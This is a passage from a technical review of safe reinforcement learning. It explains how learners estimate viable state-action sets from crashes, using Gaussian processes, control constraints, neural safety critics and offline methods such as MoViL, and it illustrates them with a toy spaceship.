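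The learner uses its estimate both to choose actions and to compute targets, the values it stores after each transition. It should count uncertain pairs as viable when computing targets, because otherwise a mistaken 0 can become permanent, as it did at height 3. But it should avoid uncertain pairs when choosing actions, because they may lead to a crash. Heim and colleagues therefore derive two sets from the same Gaussian process.

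The optimistic set contains every state-action pair whose score exceeds 0 with probability above a threshold c_opt. The estimated measure of a state is the length of the range of actions that this set contains for that state. The learner picks its actions from the cautious set, which contains every pair whose score exceeds a safety level λ with probability above a threshold c_caut.

If a ship's thrust can range from 0 to 0.5 and a pair has a mean score of 0.3, the best estimate is that the pair leads to a height where three fifths of the thrust range is viable. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the score has a 0.93 probability of exceeding 0, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and a 0.84 probability of exceeding 0.1, which is one standard deviation below. The table compares this pair, A, with two others, using c_opt = 0.6, c_caut = 0.8 and λ = 0.1.

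| Pair | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability above 0 | Probability above 0.1 | Counts as viable | Ship may try it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.63 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes | No |

Pair B has the same mean as A, but it is too uncertain for the learner to try. Pair C is almost certainly viable, but it leads to a height where only about a tenth of the thrust range would save the ship.

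Changing c_caut or c_opt can change how A is treated without new evidence about A. Raising c_caut to 0.9 would stop the ship from trying A, although A would still count as viable. The ship could try A again if λ were 0, since 0.93 is above 0.9. If c_opt rose to 0.95, A would no longer count as viable, so the estimated measure of its height would shrink, and any pair leading to that height would get a lower target from then on.

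As long as c_caut is at least as high as c_opt, every pair in the cautious set is also in the optimistic set. The learner then never deliberately tries a pair it counts as unviable, except when the cautious set offers no action.

### One pass through the algorithm

The user supplies a starting estimate, the thresholds, a starting state and a maximum number of samples. For each sample, the algorithm of Heim and colleagues then runs through these steps:

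1. Compute the optimistic set, the cautious set and the estimated measure from the current Gaussian process.
2. List the actions at the current state that belong to the cautious set.
3. If there are any, take the one whose score has the highest variance.
4. If there are none, take the action with the highest probability of belonging to the cautious set.
5. Apply the action and observe the next state and the failure signal.
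6. After a failure, store the pair with a target of 0, update the Gaussian process, and restart from a random state in the cautious set.
7. Otherwise, compute the measure of the next state from the optimistic set, store the pair with that target, update the Gaussian process, and continue from the next state.

Because the learner prefers high variance, the ship tries allowed actions about which little is known, where a sample reduces uncertainty most. When the list is empty, the fallback can't save a ship that is already unviable, but the resulting crash gives the learner a correct 0.

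Restarting is harder on hardware than in simulation because someone has to place the robot in the state the algorithm has drawn. A legged robot, for example, may be viable mid-stride but difficult to start there. The algorithm also draws the restart state from an estimate, the cautious set. If that set wrongly contains unviable states, the system can restart in one of them and is then bound to fail again.

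### Twenty crashes on a continuous spaceship

Heim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated spaceship whose position s varies continuously. As in the version with four heights, a larger s is closer to the ground, which is at s = 2. The ship chooses a thrust a between 0 and 0.5 once per second, and its position changes at the rate

ds/dt = 0.1 + tanh(0.75 s) − a.

The first two terms are gravity. Gravity equals full thrust at s ≈ 0.56, and any ship closer to the ground sinks whatever it does. About 72% of the positions between 0 and the ground are therefore unviable. But a ship in an unviable position can take a long time to crash. From s = 0.6 at full thrust, it reaches the ground after about seven seconds, so the learner records six transitions without a failure before the one in which the ship crashes.

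The researchers deliberately gave the Gaussian process a poor starting mean, so that most of the initial optimistic set lay outside the true viable set. They first set c_opt, c_caut and λ to encourage rapid exploration, then raised them during the run. After 250 samples, the estimate had nearly converged to the true viable set, which they computed separately by brute force. About 20 of the samples (8%) ended in a crash.

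This is good evidence that the method can handle unviable states. The learner got correct values only from crashes, yet it also learned to avoid positions several steps before a crash. It did so with about 20 crashes, which a table could not have done because infinitely many pairs in this system lead directly to failure.

The 8% covers only crashes, so the ship may have acted unsafely much more often than that. If every crash had ended a seven-second fall from s = 0.6, unsafe actions would have made up 140 of the 250 samples.

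A Gaussian process needs length scales, which set how quickly scores can change between neighbouring pairs, and an overall variance. Heim and colleagues could easily choose reasonable values because they had already computed the true scores, which would not be available for an unfamiliar machine. They describe choosing these values as a separate challenge in practice.

### Targets that go out of date

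In the table, a new value replaces the old one, but the Gaussian process keeps every sample with the target the learner computed at the time, even if later crashes have shown that target to be wrong. Heim and colleagues identify this as a problem with their algorithm because old estimates can interfere with newer samples.

The trace of the four-height ship shows how serious this can be. Low thrust at height 3 received the targets 3, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, and only the last is correct. Suppose a Gaussian process starts with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for this pair, and assumes that each target has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. After the four targets, its mean is 1.59 and its standard deviation is 0.24, so it gives a probability of almost 1 that this fatal action is viable.

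Additional correct samples help very slowly. If c_opt is 0.9 and we ignore samples of other pairs, the ship would have to try the same action 107 more times, crashing at height 4 each time, before the pair left the optimistic set.

The learner could avoid this by storing the state each transition led to and recomputing the transition's target whenever the estimates change. All four targets for low thrust would then become 0 as soon as the learner classified height 4 as unviable. The mean would fall to 0.18 and the probability of being viable to 0.77, so the pair would leave the optimistic set without another crash.

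Bloor and colleagues recompute targets in this way. Their method is designed for automated laboratories, where each run is an expensive experiment, and it learns task values instead of safety. It fits one Gaussian process for each time step, working backwards from the last, and after every run it recalculates all targets from the stored transitions. Across five simulated benchmarks, it reached 77% of the performance thresholds within 300 runs. Two earlier methods, which keep a table of values and move each one part of the way toward its new target, reached about half of them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recomputing, because the newer method also estimates how noisy each target is.

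Their approach would need changes to learn the safety measure. Their experiments last 8 to 20 steps, so there is always a last step to work backwards from. A ship that can hover forever has no last step, so the learner would have to repeat the recalculation until the targets stopped changing. Estimating the noise more carefully would not be enough on its own. Bloor and colleagues point out that targets with similar next states share the error in the estimate for those states, and giving each target a larger variance does not average this error away. On the spaceship, every early target for low thrust at height 3 is too high because the learner has not yet explored height 4.

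Slow learning was already a known problem for Gaussian processes in model-free reinforcement learning. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Grande, Walsh and How, 2014) showed that earlier methods of this kind take an exponential number of steps to find an optimal policy. It proposed a method that avoids this and demonstrated it on a five-dimensional aircraft simulator. The result concerns rewards, so it doesn't directly show how many samples a safety measure needs.

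### Thresholds, dimensions and a missing comparison

Heim and colleagues raise the confidence thresholds by a fixed amount with each sample, which they describe as a heuristic that speeds up convergence and reduces failures. The user chooses the rate. If the thresholds rise too slowly, the ship keeps trying doubtful actions and crashes more often. If they rise too quickly, viable pairs drop out of the optimistic set before the ship can confirm them. This lowers the targets, which can make the loss of those pairs permanent.

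Over the 250 samples, the estimated set shrank toward the true one partly because the researchers raised the confidence thresholds on a schedule. If they had continued to raise them without enough new evidence, the set would have shrunk further and excluded viable pairs. On a machine whose true viable set is unknown, nobody could tell when to stop raising the thresholds.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on larger systems. Both systems in the paper, the spaceship and a simplified running robot, have one state variable and one action. To find the measure of a state, the learner has to check the whole range of actions for that state. With 50 grid points per action, that takes 50 evaluations for the spaceship, but more than 15 billion for a robot with six independent actions. The computation for an exact Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of samples, so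 doubling the data makes it about eight times as large. Tseng (2021), in *Learning on Safe Value Functions*, noted this growth and used neural networks instead. Bloor and colleagues stopped the exact version of their method at 300 runs for the same reason, although an approximate version, whose computation grows linearly, ran for 600.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the learner could use fewer samples by treating pairs as similar when the system's dynamics relate them, instead of when their heights and thrusts are close. On the four-height ship, switching the engine off at height 1 and using low thrust at height 2 both lead to height 2, so the two pairs have the same score by definition. A Gaussian process based on distance would treat them as different. The researchers leave open how to measure this similarity and expect that scaling the method up will require a model of the dynamics.

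Finally, Heim and colleagues did not run a baseline, such as the same ship without the cautious set or with random actions, to show how many failures the unfinished estimate prevented. The equation of motion gives only a rough idea. A ship that starts at s = 0.4 and always uses half thrust crashes in its fourth second, a failure rate of 25%. A ship that starts in any viable position and always uses full thrust never crashes, but it learns almost nothing about the other actions. A fair comparison would therefore have to measure both the number of crashes and the accuracy of the learned set.

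Massiani and colleagues used the same Gaussian process learner on a similar spaceship in their study of exploration, which is the closest thing to a second run. Their ship followed a given controller wherever the estimate allowed, instead of seeking out uncertain actions. It crashed four times in 196 samples, a rate of about 2%, but the learned set underestimated the true viable set by 43%. The lower failure rate can't be attributed to the exploration method alone, because this ship also had a maximum thrust of 0.8 instead of 0.5 and began with a cautious estimate instead of a deliberately poor one.

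## Deciding where to sample

For the ship that crashed in only 2% of its samples, the final estimate left out 43% of the viable set. This gap is serious for someone who wants to know everything the ship can safely do, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to keep one controller from crashing, because that controller might never use the missing actions. In their study of exploration, Massiani and colleagues worked out which state-action pairs an estimate has to get right for a given controller.

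### Staying inside a smaller set

An agent can stay safe without knowing the whole viable set. It needs only a control constraint, which is a set of state-action pairs where every pair leads to a state that also has a pair in the set. An agent that starts in a state with a pair in the set and always chooses its actions from the set will always have an allowed action, so it never fails.

For the four-height ship, low thrust at height 1 is a control constraint on its own, because the ship stays at height 1. Switching the engine off at height 2 is viable but is not a control constraint on its own, because it takes the ship to height 3, where the set contains no action. Adding high thrust at height 3 makes the set a control constraint. The union of any two control constraints is also a control constraint, and the largest is the viable set.

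Two other papers use the same idea under different names. *Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets* (Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues, 2026) calls it a state-control invariant set. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) calls it a feasible zone and uses a stricter version for uncertain models, in which every next state the model allows must have a pair in the set.

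### The pairs that matter to one controller

Suppose an engineer already has a nominal policy π, a controller that pursues the task without regard to safety, and a set K of permitted state-action pairs. In each state s, the constrained controller solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖a − π(s)‖² over actions a, subject to (s, a) being in K.

The controller uses the nominal action if K permits it, and otherwise the nearest permitted action. If K is the viable set, this is the safe controller closest to the nominal policy. Massiani and colleagues asked which other sets produce the same controller.

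K can be wrong in two ways. It can omit the best safe action, meaning the viable action nearest to the nominal action π(s). It can also include an unviable action that is at least as near to π(s), which the controller might then choose. The critical set contains every state-action pair that could cause this second error in a viable state. The theorem states that if K contains all the best safe actions, the constrained controller is correct in every viable state if and only if K contains no critical pair.

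If K contains no critical pair, the controller chooses a best safe action. Since K contains the best safe action, the controller's choice is at least as close to the nominal action as that one. An unviable choice this close would be critical, so the choice must be viable, and no viable action is closer than the best safe one. If K does contain a critical pair, the nearest permitted actions in that state include an unviable one, so the controller no longer matches the best safe controller.

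Suppose a nominal policy always uses low thrust and the three thrust settings are evenly spaced. The table shows what K must do with each pair.

| Height | Thrust off | Low thrust | High thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | Permit | Either |
| 2 | Either | Permit | Either |
| 3 | Exclude | Exclude | Permit |
| 4 | Either | Either | Either |

The critical pairs are low thrust and thrust off at height 3. Low thrust is critical because it is the nominal action. Thrust off is critical because it is as far from low thrust as high thrust is, so a controller that permitted both thrust off and high thrust could pick thrust off, which is fatal. If high thrust were slightly closer to low thrust, the learner could leave thrust off in K without harm.

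Seven of the twelve pairs are free, so 128 different sets work equally well. One of them rates every action at height 4 as safe. This is false but harmless, because a ship that starts at a viable height and obeys K never reaches height 4. Researchers usually prefer cautious estimates of safe sets, but Massiani and colleagues conclude that this caution is unnecessary when the set only has to constrain one known controller.

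### Crashes the theorem does not remove

The theorem describes which finished sets work, but a learner still has to find one. The learner can exclude low thrust at height 3 only after it gets height 4 right by crashing there with each of the three thrust settings, even though the finished constraint can be wrong about height 4.

From an optimistic start, it takes at least five trials to exclude both critical pairs, and four of those trials end in crashes. Learning the whole table takes two more trials but causes no more crashes.

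The saving depends on the nominal policy. If the policy always used high thrust, the nominal action would be viable at heights 1, 2 and 3, and the critical set would be empty. A constraint that permitted all twelve pairs would then work, and the ship would never have to crash. Learning the full viable set would still take four crashes.

### Random, uncertain or greedy

Random sampling eventually covers every state-action pair, whatever the controller. If an experimenter can place the four-height ship anywhere and draws all twelve pairs with equal probability, excluding the two critical pairs takes about 36 trials on average, including about 12 crashes. Those 36 trials are about two thirds of the number needed to learn the whole table.

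Many of those crashes repeat pairs the learner already knows to be fatal, so an obvious improvement is to draw at random only from pairs it has not ruled out. Castellano and colleagues bound the expected time this method takes to find every unsafe machine in their slot-machine problem. With ten machines, of which three are unsafe and cause damage on at least 1% of pulls, a player who chooses evenly among the remaining machines needs at most about 1,270 pulls on average to find all three. If each remaining machine is guaranteed only a tenth of an even share, the bound is ten times as large. Uneven sampling can therefore delay detection, but it does not raise the limit on expected unsafe pulls.

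Amine and colleagues also drew random actions from within the current estimate, in a simulation of a mass moving along a line. They knew the limits on position, velocity and force, but their algorithm did not use the equation of motion. The first two trajectories applied full force in one direction or the other, and later ones used random permitted forces. Whenever the mass left the current estimate, the algorithm added a flat boundary that excluded the action responsible. Six trajectories were enough to recover the maximal safe set exactly, mostly because the dynamics were assumed to be linear and free of noise. Three independent transitions would determine the equation of motion for this system, and an engineer could then compute the set without any failures.

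A learner can instead sample where it is most uncertain, as Heim and colleagues did within their cautious set. They tested this on the spaceship and on a simulated runner, modelled as a weight on a springy leg. The learner chose the leg's angle once per stride, and falling or reversing direction counted as failure. After 500 samples, 8% of which were failures, the estimate covered nearly all of the runner's viable set and was slightly conservative.

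The failures clustered along one edge of the viable set, where the score drops abruptly. That edge borders physically impossible pairs, such as a runner starting underground, which the simulation also counted as failures. The score shrinks gradually toward the other edges, and the learner located those with very few or no failures. Uncertainty-first sampling therefore causes the fewest failures when the safety function decreases gradually near the edge.

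Reducing uncertainty along the whole boundary of the safe set also means exploring regions the task doesn't need. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) used simulated rovers to compare an earlier method that does this with their own goal-directed method. Theirs takes a proposed destination and measures safety only at places that help to decide whether the rover can get there. It needed about 40% as many samples as the earlier method to find its first safe path across 800 artificial maps, and 30% as many in 64 scenarios on real Martian terrain.

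Fewer samples did not always mean less travel. On the Martian maps, a third method needed 38% as many samples as the earlier one but had only 0.7% of its exploration cost, compared with 13% for the goal-directed method. However, the third method could not guarantee finding a path. The rovers' learning problem was also easier than the spaceship's, because the rovers knew where each move led and could measure the steepness of the ground. Since steepness was assumed to vary smoothly, they could judge a dangerous slope from safe ground nearby, whereas the ship learns about height 4 by crashing.

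Greedy sampling is the strategy most focused on the task. The learner runs the constrained controller with its current estimate and records what happens. If the estimate permits no action, the learner can take any action, such as the one the nominal policy would choose. Massiani and colleagues argue that no separate exploration is necessary, because the controller ranks any critical pair still in the estimate at least as high as the best safe action. It therefore keeps choosing such pairs until the learner has excluded them.

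The greedy ship starts with an optimistic table and breaks ties at random, and the experimenter returns the ship to height 3 after every crash. The ship excludes both critical pairs in about ten trials, crashing five times. It never switches the engine off at height 2, so the table entry for that state and action stays wrong. If it always started at height 1 or 2, it would hover there at low thrust, never crash, and learn nothing about height 3.

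Greedy sampling removes unviable actions that the estimate wrongly permits, but it may never restore the best safe action if the estimate wrongly excludes it. For example, if a table started with low thrust at height 2 marked as unsafe, the ship would always use another setting there, and the table would never be corrected. The ship would stay safe but depart from its task unnecessarily. Starting with an optimistic estimate prevents this but causes more early crashes. A Gaussian process can also correct the error by generalizing from nearby actions, but it isn't guaranteed to.

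Methods that set an explicit threshold for acceptable risk involve the same trade-off. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) found that a loose threshold let the agent cover more of the state space but made exploration catastrophically unsafe.

### The same ship with two nominal policies

Massiani and colleagues tested greedy sampling on their continuous spaceship. The constrained controller chose the actions, and the Gaussian process learner updated the estimate. Each experiment had two batches of ten episodes, and the researchers adjusted the Gaussian process's settings after each batch. Each episode began in a random state inside the current estimate and ended after a crash or ten steps.

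In the first experiment, which produced the 2% crash rate, the nominal thrust at position s was 0.7 − 0.3s. The cautious starting estimate represented a controller that an engineer trusts only around one operating point. All four crashes came in the first 15 episodes. By the end, the constrained controller was safe in nearly the whole viability kernel. Its thrust differed from the best safe controller's by 2% of the thrust range on average and by 10% at most. This supports the claim that a very incomplete constraint can still be accurate where the controller uses it.

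The evidence about failures is weaker. Four crashes in 20 episodes is a rate of 20%, which is more relevant than the rate per sample if every crash means repairing the ship. The last five episodes had no crashes, but a controller that crashed in one episode out of five would get through five in a row about a third of the time.

The second experiment used the same design, but its nominal policy proposed thrusts uniformly at random. This policy may propose any action, so every unviable action in a viable state is critical and the learner has to find the entire boundary. After 197 samples, almost the same number as in the first experiment, the estimate omitted only 9% of the viable set, compared with 43% in the first. Massiani and colleagues give no failure count for this run in their text, so it is unclear how many additional crashes the wider coverage required.

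### When the policy changes

A constraint that is correct for one policy can be wrong for another. Suppose the ship has always used high thrust, and its constraint permits all twelve pairs. The owner then switches to low thrust to save fuel. The two pairs at height 3 become critical, but the constraint permits both, so the ship crashes the next time it starts there, even though no entry in the table has changed. Where the old constraint excludes viable actions, the new policy will be safe but needlessly restricted.

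This is a problem even during training if the agent learns its task and its safety constraint together, because each improvement to the task policy can move the critical set. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how many more samples a changing policy requires. Because the critical set can move, a successful test of the old policy is also poor evidence about the new one.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the long-run safety of a state-action pair, on a large store of past transitions. The store includes unsafe and near-unsafe transitions from earlier policies, so the critic doesn't forget dangers that the current policy avoids. In some episodes they also run a backup policy, trained to choose the actions that the critic rates safest, which adds samples that a purely greedy learner would not collect. In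 a simulated walking task, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had to keep its body out of a protected region. It reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the task reward it earned without the safety filter. These figures are for the complete method and don't separate the effects of the stored transitions and the backup episodes.

Learning the whole viable set would handle a change of task, but not a change of machine. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) points out that a learned constraint can describe unviable states instead of failures, and that these states depend on the dynamics of the system that collected the data. For example, a crash is defined the same way for a heavier ship with the same engine, but that ship may already be unable to avoid one at height 3.

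## Learning with neural networks and recorded data

A humanoid robot with 29 joints, like the one Zhang and colleagues simulated, has far too many states for a table, and an exact Gaussian process becomes too slow after a few thousand samples. Learners for such systems usually use a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (weights) that training tunes to fit the data. A network can learn from millions of transitions because the time to score a pair doesn't grow with the amount of data. But correcting the score of one pair also changes the scores of others, and a plain network doesn't estimate its uncertainty.

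### Targets from the network itself

Training usually repeats four steps:

1. Store each new transition in a memory.
2. Draw a random batch of transitions from the memory.
3. Compute a target for each one. After a failure, the target is a known value. Otherwise, the learner applies the recursion to the network's own scores at the next state.
4. Adjust the weights slightly, so that the scores move closer to the targets.

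The learner recomputes targets from stored transitions, so it avoids the outdated targets that built up in the Gaussian process of Heim and colleagues. However, the targets now change whenever the network's weights change, so many learners compute them with a second copy of the network whose weights slowly follow those of the first. When actions are continuous, the learner also can't check every action at the next state. Zhang and colleagues use their backup policy to propose the action that goes into the target.

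Errors can spread through these targets. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, derive a limit on how much. In simplified form, the largest error e after round k satisfies

e_k ≤ δ_k + γ e_{k−1},

where δ_k is the largest error in fitting that round's targets. If the network misses its targets by up to 0.01 in every round and γ is 0.99, the limit rises toward 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. A discounted risk of failure lies between 0 and 1, so at that point the limit rules out nothing.

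This is a worst case, but *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) found that errors do accumulate in practice. The test task was a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row, where one action in each state moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The paper compared a network trained on one-step targets with one trained on 64-step targets. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step network was much further from the true values, and its error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little.

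The lock involves rewards instead of safety, but information about a distant crash has to travel back through stored scores in the same way. A small training error therefore shows only that the scores are consistent with one another. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning (2026)*, if the network scores sequences of h actions instead of single actions, the accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and h = 10, that factor falls from 100 to about 10, but the network then has to fit scores for ten-action sequences.

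Zhang and colleagues call their critic's score a practical estimate, not a formal certificate, because of these approximation errors and the distortion from discounting. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list a similar open problem for Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable. It is unclear when such a proof remains valid if a network approximates the function, or if the system reaches states unlike those in the data.

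### Actions missing from the record

A learner can also train entirely on previously recorded transitions, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Training causes no failures because the system does not operate during it. But the recorded data must include failures, because the learner can learn what is unsafe only from those transitions.

Gaps in the record are harder to deal with. Suppose a log of the four-height spaceship includes crashes from height 4 with the engine off and at low thrust, but has no data for high thrust there. The network has to extrapolate a score for high thrust, which might wrongly mark it as safe. The recursion uses the best action at the next state, so low thrust at height 3 then gets a safe target too. A learner that could explore would eventually try high thrust at height 4, crash, and correct the score, but an offline learner has no recorded transition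 to correct it with.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* explains that maximizing over actions tends to select the action whose value is most overestimated, and the targets then carry that error back to earlier states. Kumar and colleagues observed such a failure on a simulated running robot. The network, trained on an expert's recorded data, predicted very large positive returns, but the robot's actual returns were negative. Adding more data didn't fix this.

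Their remedy is to consider only actions that are reasonably likely under the policy that produced the log. This reduces errors from untried actions, but it can make a viable state look doomed. If the log never showed high thrust at height 3, the restricted learner would classify that state as doomed even if high thrust would save the ship. Another response to uncertain scores is to use conservative safety critics, which deliberately overestimate risk.

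### Standard Q-learning with a safety reward

Sue and colleagues designed the filter in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* to work with existing reinforcement learning software. They keep standard Q-learning but change the reward, so that the learned Q-value measures safety instead of progress on a task. When a nominal policy proposes an action, the filter blocks it if its Q-value is below a threshold, so the same filter can work with many nominal policies.

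A simple reward shows how such a threshold works, though it is not the formula Sue and colleagues use. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step it begins outside the failure set, and nothing after a failure. With γ = 0.99, an agent that never fails has a value of 100, and one that is certain to fail after n steps has a value of 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). A threshold of 80 is equivalent to permitting a discounted risk below 0.2, so it also permits states from which failure is certain but more than 160 steps away.

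Sue and colleagues support their choice of threshold with a theoretical analysis that applies only to the optimal Q-function. The guarantee does not hold for a network that has not reached the optimum, and the user has to tune the threshold by experiment.

The researchers tested the filter on two simulated systems and a physical soft robotic limb. The simulated systems were a mass pushed along a line and a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. For the limb, they recorded random motions, fitted a simulator to the recordings, and trained the filter in that simulator. The Q-learner therefore made its mistakes in simulation, but the real limb made its random motions without a filter to restrain it. The limb's filter used a threshold of 90, which has meaning only on the scale of its reward.

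The simulator in the limb experiment is a learned model of the dynamics, so the experiment as a whole was not model-free. If the simulator wrongly predicted that a motion stayed within bounds, the filter would learn that the motion was safe.

### Learning how fast safety changes

A filter that replaces the nominal action only when the safety score falls below a threshold can make a machine jerk, because the change is sudden. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) avoids this by learning both the safety score and how quickly each action would change it.

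Their learner measures a numerical margin c at fixed intervals, such as the distance to a wall. One network estimates the discounted worst future margin, V. A second estimates the rate at which V would change under any input u. They assume that the system is control-affine, meaning that its rate of change is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the input:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

The learner doesn't know f or g, but this structure makes the rate of change of V linear in u. At each step, the filter solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. It finds the input closest to the nominal one that satisfies a linear safety constraint and the motor limits.

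Suppose the second network estimates that V changes at a rate of −1 + 2u per second, and the nominal policy proposes u = −0.5. That input would lower V by 2 per second. In the usual form of the constraint, V may fall no faster than a user-chosen constant α times its current value. With α = 2 and V = 0.4, the limit is 0.8 per second, so the filter raises u to 0.1. With V = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 per second, so the filter raises u to 0.4. The correction therefore grows gradually as the system approaches danger. A larger α lets the nominal policy act more aggressively.

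Kim and Kim prove a contraction result for each network's update. The result for V assumes that a term based on V's rate of change stays fixed, and the result for the rate of change assumes that V stays fixed. Training changes both, so neither theorem alone covers the full process. They state that V and its rate of change converge to the correct discounted value and its derivative in an "exact setting", without network fitting error. In a simulation of a mass on a line, the learned safe set closely matched the true set given by a formula, including its sharp edges.

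The learner began with untrained networks and collected its own transitions, including the failures, while a standard algorithm learned the task in simulation. The tasks were balancing a double pendulum on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. Both rewarded risky behaviour, such as moving the cart far from the centre. Kim and Kim report that training with their filter produced far fewer failures and higher rewards than training with the same algorithm unfiltered or with two other safety methods. A version of their filter that switched abruptly also did worse, which supports their case for gradual corrections. The hopping robot is an especially useful test because its foot's impacts with the ground violate the theory's assumption of smooth dynamics.

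### Shrinking a safe set layer by layer

Wang and Zhang avoid fitting a long-run safety score to set boundaries in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MoViL, learns a series of shrinking sets from a fixed record. It applies the same idea as the trimming procedure for the spaceship, but to states instead of state-action pairs. Let K₀ be the set of non-failed states. Each new set is

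K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k),

where Pre(K) contains every state from which some action leads into K with probability one. K_k therefore contains the states from which the system can survive at least k more steps. Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to the viability kernel if K₀ is closed, the actions form a closed and bounded set, and the dynamics are continuous.

A learner without a model can't compute Pre(K), so MoViL estimates it from labels. At layer k, a recorded transition gets the label 1 if it caused no violation and its next state belongs to the set from layer k − 1. Otherwise it gets 0. A network then estimates, for each state, the share of recorded actions labeled 1. The state stays in the set if this share is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1.

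Suppose that at height 3 the ship's log has the engine off in 50% of transitions, low thrust in 30% and high thrust in 20%. With perfect estimates, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Set that determines the labels | Share labelled 1 at height 3 | Share labelled 1 at height 4 | New set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 50% | 0% | {1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3} | 20% | 0% | {1, 2, 3} |

Low thrust at height 3 counts as safe in the first layer, but not after height 4 has been removed from the set. The labels are always 0 or 1, so unlike discounted scores, they don't shrink as the horizon gets longer.

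One successful action is enough to make a state viable, even if most recorded actions there were fatal. Training therefore weights label 1 by 0.995 and label 0 by 0.005. If 20% of a state's labels are 1, the network's raw output is about 0.98, and a later calibration step converts it back to an estimate of that share.

### Why wrong exclusions are permanent

Suppose high thrust made up only 5% of the log at height 3. The second layer would exclude height 3 because 5% is below the 10% cut-off, even though the ship can hover there forever. The exclusion is permanent because each new set is a subset of the previous one. It can also spread to height 2, where switching the engine off leads to height 3. That action would now get the label 0, and height 2 could be excluded too if the log contained few other actions there.

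Later layers can correct a wrong inclusion because each one tests the state again. If the first layer had mistakenly kept height 4, the second could remove it, and the third could then give low thrust at height 3 its correct label. Correction isn't guaranteed, since a network might repeat the same mistake at every layer.

MoViL uses the recorded trajectories to reduce wrong exclusions. If a ship recorded at height 3 flew for 50 more steps without a violation, MoViL keeps that recorded state in the set through layer 50, whatever the network estimates. On eight benchmark tasks, removing this protection raised the average cost of violations and lowered the reward.

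Wang and Zhang also prove a recovery theorem that allows some fitting error. It has four conditions:

- The dynamics are deterministic, and the conditions of the convergence theorem above hold.
- There is a set C of non-failed states where the recorded behaviour stays in C without a violation with probability at least α at each step.
- At every layer, and for every state still in the set, the estimated share is at most ε₋ too low and at most ε₊ too high.
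- The cut-off satisfies ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋.

The learned set then always contains C and never contains a state outside the true K_k. In the limit, it lies between C and the viability kernel. If the whole kernel satisfies the condition on C, the method recovers it exactly. With α = 0.2 and p_min = 0.1, the estimates can be too low by up to 0.1, but any overestimate must be less than 0.1.

Errors within these limits don't accumulate, because the cut-off turns each estimate into a correct yes or no before the next layer uses it, whereas a discounted recursion passes the error on. But the limits must hold for every remaining state at every layer, including states with little or no data nearby, so a low average error on held-out data doesn't guarantee that they do. The theorem also covers only the learned sets, not the separate networks that MoViL trains on the final labels and uses to screen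 actions.

### A check against a known answer

Wang and Zhang tested the learned sets on a Dubins car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They recorded 200,000 simulated transitions with random or full steering. They then compared the learned sets, on 60,000 states, with a reference solution computed on a grid from the true equations of motion. They also tested FISOR, which learns a discounted safety score from the same transitions, and FVI, which uses the known dynamics.

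| Method | Overlap with the reference set | Unviable states rated safe | Viable states rated unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| FVI | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

MoViL had the best overlap but also the highest rate of dangerous errors. FISOR did better on this test for a user who can tolerate lost performance but not crashes.

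The test conditions were favourable because the random steering covered many actions, which helps to satisfy the theorem's condition on recorded behaviour, and because failures were never far away. A car heading straight for the obstacle can still turn away until it is about 0.7 units from the edge. After that, it crashes within about one second, or ten steps. MoViL's accuracy levelled off at around layer 10, so the test gives little evidence about failures hundreds of steps ahead. The failures in the data came from simulated cars steering at random, and training caused no further failures.

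### Seventeen tasks and a copied policy

Wang and Zhang then used 17 simulated tasks from a public benchmark. In eight, a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot had to move along a corridor or around a circle without leaving a safe region. The other nine were driving tasks that combined three levels of road complexity with three traffic densities.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had created the records by training safe reinforcement learning agents in simulators, with different limits on violations. MoViL's training caused no further violations, but it depended on records of the ones those agents had caused. The same approach on physical machines would need a comparable record of real failures or a simulator to simulate them.

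Wang and Zhang trained MoViL three times on each task and ran 20 test episodes per trained system. Its average cost stayed below the limit of 10 on all 17 tasks, at about 0.4 per episode on the first eight and 0.3 on the driving tasks. These rates are low but above the method's goal of zero violations. GSCO, a competing method, also met every limit, but with higher average costs and lower average rewards. Some other methods earned more reward but often exceeded the limit.

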